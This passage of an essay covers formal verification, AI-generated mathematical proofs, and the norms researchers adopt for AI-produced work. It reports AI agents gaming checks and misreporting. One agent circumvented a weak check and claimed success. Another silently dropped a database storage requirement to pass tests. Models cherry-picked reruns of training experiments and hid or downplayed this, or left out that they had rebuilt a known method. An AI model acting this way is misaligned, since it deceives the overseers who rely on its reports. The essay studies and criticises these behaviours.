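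The Riemann hypothesis is also the most favourable case for the view that understanding follows a certificate. It is the most famous problem in the subject, talks about it fill lecture theatres, and several number theorists dropped other work to write about it. A clear account of the proof in a few years would not show that anyone will do the same for an obscure manuscript in OpenAI's October release. Failure would be more informative, because if the upper bound is still opaque after years of attention from the best people in the field, it will be hard to maintain that explanations come in due course. Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects distilling the ideas to take years. In the meantime, anyone can follow progress by counting how many of the thirteen hypotheses on Rubinstein's list have a proof that people can read.

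## AI-generated work that has no theorem to check

Lean could confirm the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians had long agreed on what it means, and Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it. Most AI-generated work has no such agreed formal statement. How well the rigorization analogy applies outside mathematics depends on how much of that work people can specify precisely enough for a program to check.

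### Three files from one agent

Suppose an AI agent delivers a proof of a theorem, a program that sorts lists of numbers, and a report concluding that a new way of training language models works better than the standard one.

In the familiar case of a theorem, a kernel checks the proof and a person reads the statement. A sorting program needs a specification, and the obvious one, that its output must be in increasing order, is too weak. *Week 9*, a set of course notes on Lean, points out that a program that always returns the empty list would satisfy it, since an empty list has no two items out of order. Pucella's *Interfaces and Specifications* (2009) gives the example of a program that returns only the first item of any list.

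A natural repair is to require the output to contain every item of the input and nothing else. But given 3, 1, 3, a program could then return 1, 3. The specification has to count repeats, so the standard version requires the output to be a permutation of the input, with the same items the same number of times. In Lean it can read:

```lean
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs
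```

Here f is the program and xs is any list. The part before ∧ requires each item of the output to be no larger than the items after it, and the part after ∧ requires the output to be a permutation of the input. *Week 9* has an equivalent definition but wrongly states in its prose that returning the empty list would satisfy the permutation requirement alone. Returning the input unchanged would do that.

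A proof that a program meets this specification covers every possible list, which no set of tests can do. It doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out, such as speed. A program that tried every ordering until it found a sorted one would meet the specification, but 20 items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 77 years.

A kernel can check parts of the training report, such as whether the average score matches the recorded scores. It cannot check whether those scores came from the runs the report describes, whether the agent tested the standard method fairly, or whether the new method would help a different model. Somebody could add "the records are accurate and the comparison is fair" as an axiom and derive the conclusion formally, but the axiom would then contain everything a reader might doubt. Mathematicians can derive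 nearly all their theorems from ZFC, but no accepted axioms imply that one training method beats another, so people have to run the experiment.

### Programs that come with proofs

Of the other two files, the sorting program is closer to mathematics, and AI systems now verify much larger programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how many Claude agents worked in parallel to verify xv6, a small operating system, in Rocq. The agents could revise the specifications of individual functions as well as the proofs. If two of these specifications conflict, the proof of the top-level theorem about the system fails.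 People can therefore concentrate on checking the top-level statement, as they can with Axiom's formalization of the classification of finite simple groups.

AI agents still have uneven success at writing programs and proving that they meet their specifications. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) built 43 Lean projects from real code repositories, with 2,705 specifications in total, and asked agents to write the programs and prove that they met every specification. The best agent completed 27 projects, and ten projects were not completed by any agent tested.

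Ye and colleagues give the example of a bank ledger in which one specification requires a newly created account to have a balance of zero. A program that also emptied every other account would satisfy it, so the project needs further specifications to rule that out. The team reviewed all its specifications by hand, yet errors remained. They found several by letting agents submit formal proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference program was wrong. The kernel can check these proofs, but the method mainly exposes specifications that require too much. An agent has no reason to report one that requires too little, because it is easier to satisfy.

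People often choose to verify a modest property because they can state it reliably. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents wrote 22 proofs about the decompression code in a widely used library, and people approved every change to a specification. The proofs covered memory safety, which means that the code never reads or writes memory it shouldn't. One function used a control structure that the verification tool did not support, so the proof covers a rewritten version of that function. In 2024 somebody hid a back door in the release files of xz-utils, the package that contains the library, and a memory-safety proof for the decoder would not have revealed it.

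### Specifications that agents write

If an agent also writes the specification, a proof may show only that its code matches its own specification. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Around a quarter of the model's patches that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some input. The share of problems it solved rose from 85.0 to 95.1 per cent when it was given a correct formal specification. When it had to write its own, it did no better than with none, and only 56 per cent of its specifications passed an audit.

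The usual fault was to specify only part of the required behaviour. In one of the problems, plotting software cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the edges of the plot wrongly. Ma and colleagues specify that the plot's frame must contain every data point and that each side must touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, a frame far too large for the data would pass, just as an empty list passes if a sorting program's output only has to be in order.

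Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, tested specification writing separately, on 581 problems from programming competitions. They ran each specification on known right and wrong answers, including cases that competitors had devised to break one another's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a faithful specification for 77.8 per cent of the problems, and other leading models did so for 51 to 58 per cent. Models often failed on problems for which they could write a correct program. An AI model asked to judge the specifications missed 26 per cent of the failures that the tests caught.

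Several stronger models have appeared since these studies, so the percentages are probably out of date, but the kinds of fault are likely to last longer. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that agents wrote and proved correct but that still had some defects. One encoder was correct for only one of its possible settings, and a transposed step in deriving a cryptographic key passed every proof. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

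In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data. The result passed its tests. Lorica contrasts this with lean-zip, a compression program with a Lean proof that decompressing a compressed file always recovers the original. An agent can rewrite such a program for speed, because the proof will fail if the rewrite loses data. This is a good argument for verified software, but it covers only requirements that somebody has written down. A program that compressed nothing would also recover every file, so the specification has to include the compression format or some limit on size.

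Whoever wants a proof settles the theorem's statement before anyone submits one, and people who want other kinds of work can similarly settle the requirements first. This is harder for software because users often discover what they want by using the program. Unlike the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has not changed since the seventeenth century, the requirements for a company's billing software may change every month.

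### A claim about a training method

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested a case much like the training report. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how it gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and asked for a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a technique people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and which neither model had seen.

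Sol's technique achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's produced no improvement. A more generous comparison puts Sol's figure at 35 per cent, but Sol's technique slowed training considerably. The lower figure compares scores after similar running times and counts only the changes that the task allowed. Both calculations can be arithmetically correct, and a kernel cannot decide which comparison is fair.

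Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Suppose a method has no effect and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. A single run will show no gain on average, but the best of 20 will show a gain of about 1.9 points. Every number in a report of that best run could be accurate. Owen and Bye found from the transcripts that both models recognized the reruns would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

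The researchers could tell that the write-ups were misleading because they had the transcripts and a known result to compare with, which an ordinary reader would not have had. Newer models did better on the task, but the human method was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding that method, and did not mention this.

### What the original authors thought

Unlike Epoch's task, the research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) had no score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when data have changed. For each question, Claude had six days, 3,000 dollars' worth of model use, and computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same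 questions, and they graded the results as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and produced complete papers. Both papers received clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, and the agents added caveats instead of changing direction.

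Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. The difference may come from the tasks, since Epoch's models had a number to raise and these agents did not. But the main models also differed, and the study had only five runs on two questions. The reviewers also had their own answers in mind and knew that an AI system had written the papers. A sixth of the marks would still be hard to explain by prejudice alone, especially as the AI reviewers raised many of the same complaints.

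### Tasks with and without a verifier

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who also worked on that study, see a "growing chasm" between what AI systems can do when success is easy to verify and what they can do on open-ended tasks. If they are right, formal proof has helped catch mistakes in mathematics and has also helped AI systems improve at it, because a kernel can check a model's proofs millions of times during training. Models can't practise research in the same way because nobody has an equally dependable judge of it.

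Kirgis and colleagues considered whether AI reviewers could become that judge. Their AI reviewers reliably rejected the two papers they were given, but both papers were bad, so the reviewers might have rejected anything. Human reviewers are an unreliable standard for training them. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice gave some of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. By contrast, several independent proof-checking kernels all accepted Alpöge's proof.

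The chasm is not a fixed boundary between mathematics and everything else. Much AI research consists of improving a known score, and agents have already beaten human experts at some tasks of that kind. Present ability is also an unreliable guide to next year's. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR in November, also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Still, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models that month on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Stronger models may close this gap in ability, but readers may still find it just as hard to tell good work from bad.

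### Formal guarantees for AI systems

Some researchers want to extend formal proof to the behaviour of AI systems themselves. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model might describe how each dose changes a patient's blood sugar, and the specification might give the range blood sugar must stay within.

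The proof resembles the one for the sorting program, but the world model resembles the training report because it is a claim about how bodies respond to insulin, which only measurements can support. Andrew Dickson made this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that proofs concern symbols and not the world, and that the dangers people most want to rule out, such as an engineered disease, involve systems too complicated to model. Even a perfect model would need accurate measurements of the initial conditions.

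Defenders can answer that the framework guarantees safety only relative to a model, which people can inspect and test. The guarantee may also limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out. Engineers already rely on calculations of this kind for bridges and aircraft. This reply works well in simple or human-built surroundings. It is much weaker for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of users, because the world model would have to include the users.

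Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed the idea with a £59 million programme under Dalrymple. Since then, writing proofs has come to take far less work, as the 123 libraries and the verified proof checkers show. But the proofs about those programs only had to model a processor with documented behaviour or a set of logical rules, not a patient or a market.

### Preregistration and replication

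The sciences offer a better precedent for the training report, because researchers there tightened their standards in response to problems very like the one Epoch found. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn calculated what happens when researchers try several reasonable-looking analyses and report one that works. The chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist rose from the nominal 5 per cent to about 61 per cent. In 2015 a large collaboration reported the results of repeating 100 psychology experiments. Of the originals, 97 per cent had found a statistically significant effect, compared with 36 per cent of the repeats.

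One response was preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the data. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became a requirement, 17 reported a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, only two did. The fall from 57 to 8 per cent is hard to dismiss, though registration may not explain all of it, because other practices changed over the same period.

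A preregistered plan is a specification for an experiment. For the training report, it could require five runs of each method at equal computing time, with the average as the result. An agent that reported the best of 20 runs would then break its own plan. AI agents may be easier to hold to such a plan than people are. A psychologist can try out an experiment privately before registering it, but an agent's computers can record every run, provided that somebody other than the agent keeps the records.

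A plan removes some ways of reaching a false conclusion, but unlike a formal proof, it cannot show that the conclusion is true. Readers gain confidence when other people repeat the experiment. The psychology collaboration needed almost four years to do this, and a similar project in cancer biology set out to repeat 193 experiments and completed 50 in eight years. Con-leche accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in just over three minutes because a kernel doesn't have to find the proof again. Someone who repeats a training experiment has to pay for the computing again, so there is little generator–verifier gap to exploit.

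Independent researchers could rerun a random one in ten reports at a tenth of the cost of rerunning them all. A producer that had inflated 20 reports would then face about an 88 per cent chance that they would pick at least one of them. This would discourage systematic exaggeration, although any particular report would probably go unchecked. It would also do little for medicine, where a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years to repeat, whether a person or an AI designed it.

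Preregistration and replication would not have saved the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues commissioned from rejection. The agents supplied a script that reproduced every result, so replication would have confirmed their numbers. The reviewers rejected the papers because the experiments used small or hand-picked data and could not answer the question, and it took people who had spent months on that question to explain why.

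## Whether the response has been formal proof or new norms

In 2026, mathematicians responded to doubtful AI-generated proofs with both formal proof and new norms, even though a program can check their proofs. Psychologists and medical researchers had responded to unreliable results with rules of conduct, since no program could check their conclusions. Mathematicians had already argued in the 1990s about whether a new way of producing mathematics calls for new rules.

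### Labels for speculation

In the 1980s and early 1990s, theoretical physicists predicted mathematical results using methods that nobody could make rigorous. In 1993, the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn proposed in the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society that authors label such work by writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and by putting a word such as "theoretical" in the title or abstract. They also wanted a major share of the credit to go to whoever later supplied the rigorous proof. Otherwise, they feared, somebody could claim a theorem after only sketching a proof, and colleagues would have no reason to finish it. They cited William Thurston's geometrization theorem as one example.

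Thurston replied in the same journal in 1994. He rejected the split between speculating and proving because it treats theorems as the unit of progress, a mistake he compared to printing out the first 10,000 primes (quoted in Collas 2026, *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*). "What we are producing is human understanding," he wrote. He had learned this from his own career. As a young man he proved theorems about foliations (ways of slicing a space into thin layers) so quickly that other mathematicians left the subject and advised students to avoid it. When he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into helping other people think as he did.

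Jaffe and Quinn's labels were never widely adopted, and they would be of little use for a Lean file, which contains a complete proof. The physicists had ideas but no proofs, whereas an AI system may produce a proof whose ideas nobody can extract. The worry about credit still applies, because a person who later explains such a proof may get little recognition for it. Thurston wrote his reply partly to defend a proof he had left incomplete, but people now quote it to criticize complete proofs.

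### How far formal proof has spread

By Buzzard's count, about 45 per cent of the manuscripts in OpenAI's October release had some Lean code by mid-November. There seems to be no comparable count for papers that mathematicians write with AI help. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, published by the research group Epoch AI, found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. In August, 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Quanta Magazine reported that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions. Most of these papers are unlikely to have Lean proofs, because Mathlib still lacks many modern definitions.

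Where Lean code exists, the standard for trusting it spread quickly. Buzzard published his four questions on November 12. Nine days later the Lean and Mathlib communities treated them as the official criteria for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the nonprofit that develops Lean endorsed the result.

Buzzard's list is itself an informal norm, though. He published it on a blog, and no program enforces it. The communities' statement reads "We hereby certify", and its evidence for the first criterion is that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's definition. Anyone can rerun the kernels, but most people who now believe the theorem rely on a group of experts who vouched for the whole procedure.

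Some mathematicians deal with false results by having an AI model check their drafts, as Gehrunger described in Proofs and Prompts. This new habit doesn't require formal proof in Lean, so it works even for papers whose definitions aren't in Mathlib.

### Authorship and disclosure

The fullest set of new norms is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). A working group of 16 people drafted it after a conference in the Netherlands and published it on June 2. More than 4,400 people have signed, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it.

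The working group asks mathematicians to describe the tools they used in a separate section of each paper, to reserve authorship for people, and to take sole responsibility for the correctness of what they publish. It is more guarded about formal proof. Authors should provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate", and professional organizations might insist on formal verification "when appropriate" or require a human description of the central arguments. The group also warns that formalizations can mislead when the code doesn't match the ordinary mathematics. The Mathlib Initiative and the institute for computer-aided reasoning that Avigad directs both endorsed the declaration, so people who build formal tools evidently accept this caution.

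Tim Gowers, a Fields Medallist, and Thomas Hales had not signed by the end of July because of the clause on human authorship. Michael Harris, a member of the working group, describes their objection in Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!* Gowers imagines an AI system that reads the literature, solves problems it finds there and formalizes the solutions. Nobody would seriously doubt the results, and no human would have anything to take credit or responsibility for. Harris answers that authorship is a social convention. In 1994 the physicists who ran one of Fermilab's large detectors required anyone who wanted to be an author to work twelve hours a week, a number that no logical argument could have produced.

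Gowers's example is the best case for formal proof making a norm unnecessary. An author's promise that the steps are right adds nothing once a proof assistant's kernel has accepted them. But the Leiden group also makes authors responsible for citing earlier work, which a kernel does not check, and somebody has to answer for whether the code states the paper's main theorem. An AI system might one day handle both the citations and the theorem statement well, but readers would still want to know whom to contact if it made a mistake.

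In an earlier release, in August, OpenAI published solutions to ten long-open problems, with Lean proofs, and declined to claim human authorship. Collas thinks this refusal follows the declaration, whereas Harris thinks OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from it. The clause therefore leaves it unclear what to do when no person wrote the proof. Collas also complains that the manuscript names nobody a reader could write to.

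Disclosure has met less resistance. arXiv, the preprint server used by mathematicians and many other scientists, already requires authors to report significant use of generative AI and does not let them list it as an author. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences should require details of how authors used AI. In his own disclosure, he says he used a model to find examples and legal precedents, recall words he had forgotten, and help with the bibliography. A reader worried about invented references can see from this that AI helped with the bibliography, which a general statement that he used AI would not show.

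Individuals also enforce the norm. De Bie (2026) describes in *On AI statements in mathematics papers* how he opened every new arXiv paper in two subject areas during one week in September to check for an AI statement. He also set out to write politely to authors about their responsibility to report their methods. Such pressure may explain part of the rise from 4 per cent to about half. The figures depend on authors' candour as well as their use of AI, so they don't show how fast mathematicians took up AI.

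### Two papers a month

Disclosure does not reduce the number of papers. From October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Volunteer moderators decide whether a submission belongs on the server, but they do not referee it. They used to rely on one person being able to write only so many papers.

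Monthly submissions across all fields on the server more than doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, roughly one for every four or five papers.

arXiv received 42,152 papers in October, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4 per cent more than in September, but only 1 per cent more per day, since October is a day longer. Submissions had grown by an average of nearly 3 per cent a month over the previous two years, so a single month can't show whether the author cap slowed that growth.

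The cap is also easy to get around. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that it applies to the person who submits a paper, not to the co-authors, so five colleagues who take turns submitting could post ten papers a month. Under the cap, one person would need thirty years to post 722 manuscripts, but a company can publish them elsewhere.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's cap on submissions ties the pace of science to the time its volunteer moderators can spare, and notes that even rejected submissions count towards the cap. This description is fair, and the cap does treat careful and careless authors alike. But readers' time is limited too, and without a cap more papers would wait for readers instead of moderators.

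### Results that nobody has digested

The shortage of readers also worried 25 Fields Medallists. On September 11, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, they issued *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao (2026) posted on his blog. They accept that AI can solve major problems but object to companies treating the problems as benchmarks. A solution to a famous problem used to signal new insight, which other mathematicians then worked through in talks, discussions and simplifications until, ideally, students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists argue that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time for a proper write-up or for citing the earlier work.

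The statement does not mention formal proof, which would not address its complaints, since a formally checked proof can be just as hurried and hard to read. Scholze, who asked for the Liquid Tensor Experiment, signed the statement, but Gowers did not.

More than 7,200 people had signed the statement by September 16. That week, Proofs and Prompts published criticisms from two mathematicians in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians have always used theorems they don't fully understand. That is true of individuals, but somebody else usually understands the theorem and can answer questions about it. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU, agrees with the medallists that understanding matters more than output. But he writes that mathematicians have long hired and promoted one another by counting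 papers, and that the medallists missed a chance to push for change. Doğan's criticism is stronger because the statement leaves everybody's incentives unchanged.

Two other proposals would change the incentives. Trombetti built ProofForum, a website where users post AI-generated proofs and others find gaps, repair them, simplify the argument or certify it. He has posted papers there that claim to solve open problems in group theory, without having checked every detail. He suggests giving different kinds of credit for generating a proof, verifying it and making it understandable. Failed attempts would stay visible so that others need not repeat them. Trombetti welcomes Palomar, a registry of Lean-verified results, but thinks a formally correct proof may still be impossible to teach.

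Separate credit for the later work resembles what Jaffe and Quinn wanted, though Thurston might have disliked dividing the roles. But when a machine generates the proof, the roles are already divided. ProofForum's weakness is that it needs the same experts journals have trouble finding.

Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, would give academic credit for what he calls motivated explanations, which show how somebody could have thought of an idea. A proof starts with its definitions, but in Sanderson's *If math is more than proof* (2026), a motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has met the problem it solves, and it may begin with a slightly wrong idea. For example, the ε–δ definition of a limit would come after Berkeley's objection. Sanderson concedes that "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations", so hiring committees would have to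 use their judgement. They have seldom rewarded such work. Gowers spent about half his working time for some five years editing a guide to modern mathematics, and thinks he would probably not have been offered the job without a Fields Medal.

| Response | Trouble it mainly addresses | What makes people comply |
|---|---|---|
| Lean proof, judged by Buzzard's questions | False results | A kernel for the steps, experts for the statement |
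| AI review of drafts | False results | The author's own interest |
| Disclosure of AI use | Credit, and to some extent false results | Server and journal rules, colleagues |
| Human authorship | Credit | Journal policies |
| Two papers a month | Volume | arXiv refuses further papers |
| Fields medallists' statement | Unread results, credit | Nothing so far |
| ProofForum | Unread results, credit | Volunteers' interest |
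| Credit for explanations | Unread results, credit | Committees, if they adopt it |

### Who decides what counts as checked

Contrary to expectation, machine checking has not taken the place of new norms in most of the responses listed here. Only one uses a kernel, and it addresses only false results. Counting responses slightly understates the contribution of formal proof, however. Formal proof settled the truth of the Riemann hypothesis within about a day, while mathematicians have disagreed about the Leiden authorship clause since the summer.

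Suppose a journal relied on formal proof alone and accepted an AI-generated theorem only with a Lean proof. The editor would need to know which theorems AI had generated, and would usually depend on the author's disclosure. The journal would also have to decide how much AI involvement should trigger the requirement. In August, a rule covering every paper that acknowledged AI would have applied to a quarter of mathematics preprints, while a rule covering only substantial AI contributions would have applied to 6 per cent.

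Next, the editor would have to decide whose definitions to accept when Mathlib has none. Supporters of the QED project never agreed on such questions. The journal would have to name the checkers and keep them up to date, since an outdated version of nanoda accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. It would also need a rule about what "checked in Lean" means in an abstract, so that nobody mistook a proof of a corollary for a proof of Lech's conjecture. The Leiden group left all these decisions to people when it wrote "when appropriate".

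Formal proof makes the norms easier to write. A program can enforce a rule like "no holes and only the three standard axioms", unlike "be careful". But formal proof may make the other troubles worse. The Leiden group points out that automatic checking lets companies generate and check vast numbers of problems to train their models, and better models produce more papers for people to read.

Harris would like to forbid anyone to formalize his future articles, because he thinks formalizing research is nearly always a waste of time. Hales told him that such a ban would be irresponsible. Mathematicians have to settle among themselves even whether a proof should be checked by a proof assistant's kernel.

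### How a standard spreads

The ε-δ standard spread through textbooks and teaching, without any formal declaration. Cauchy put his definitions in a textbook. Weierstrass taught his in Berlin but published little about foundations, so his students spread his ideas through their notes and their own courses. Ulisse Dini wrote a rigorous textbook in Italy in 1878. G. H. Hardy, a student at Cambridge in the 1890s, later wrote that he first learned what mathematics really meant from a French textbook by Camille Jordan. Hardy's own textbook, which brought the standard to generations of British students, appeared in 1908, 87 years after Cauchy's.

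Standards can now take hold much faster. The medallists collected thousands of signatures in five days, and arXiv's cap took effect the day it was announced. Lean rejects a faulty proof as soon as someone submits it, and an AI model trained on a proof kernel's results learns the formal standard without a teacher.

The rules that spread this quickly are mostly simple, such as a limit on numbers or a requirement that code compile. Hardy, by contrast, learned a kind of judgement that he could apply to theorems Jordan had never considered. A mathematician needs similar judgement to see that a formal definition is too broad, or to choose which part of a long proof deserves a lecture. The medallists' route from talks to textbooks can still teach this, but it takes years. Trombetti doubts that it will survive if the newest arguments exist mainly as enormous formal objects, because students learn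 mathematics by reading proofs.

Teaching can also spread the new standard. Buzzard's undergraduates at Imperial College learned Lean by formalizing theorems they already understood, which is good practice for noticing when a formal statement differs from the intended theorem. Few mathematicians have had that training, so for now a small group of specialists decides whether most Lean statements mean what their authors claim.
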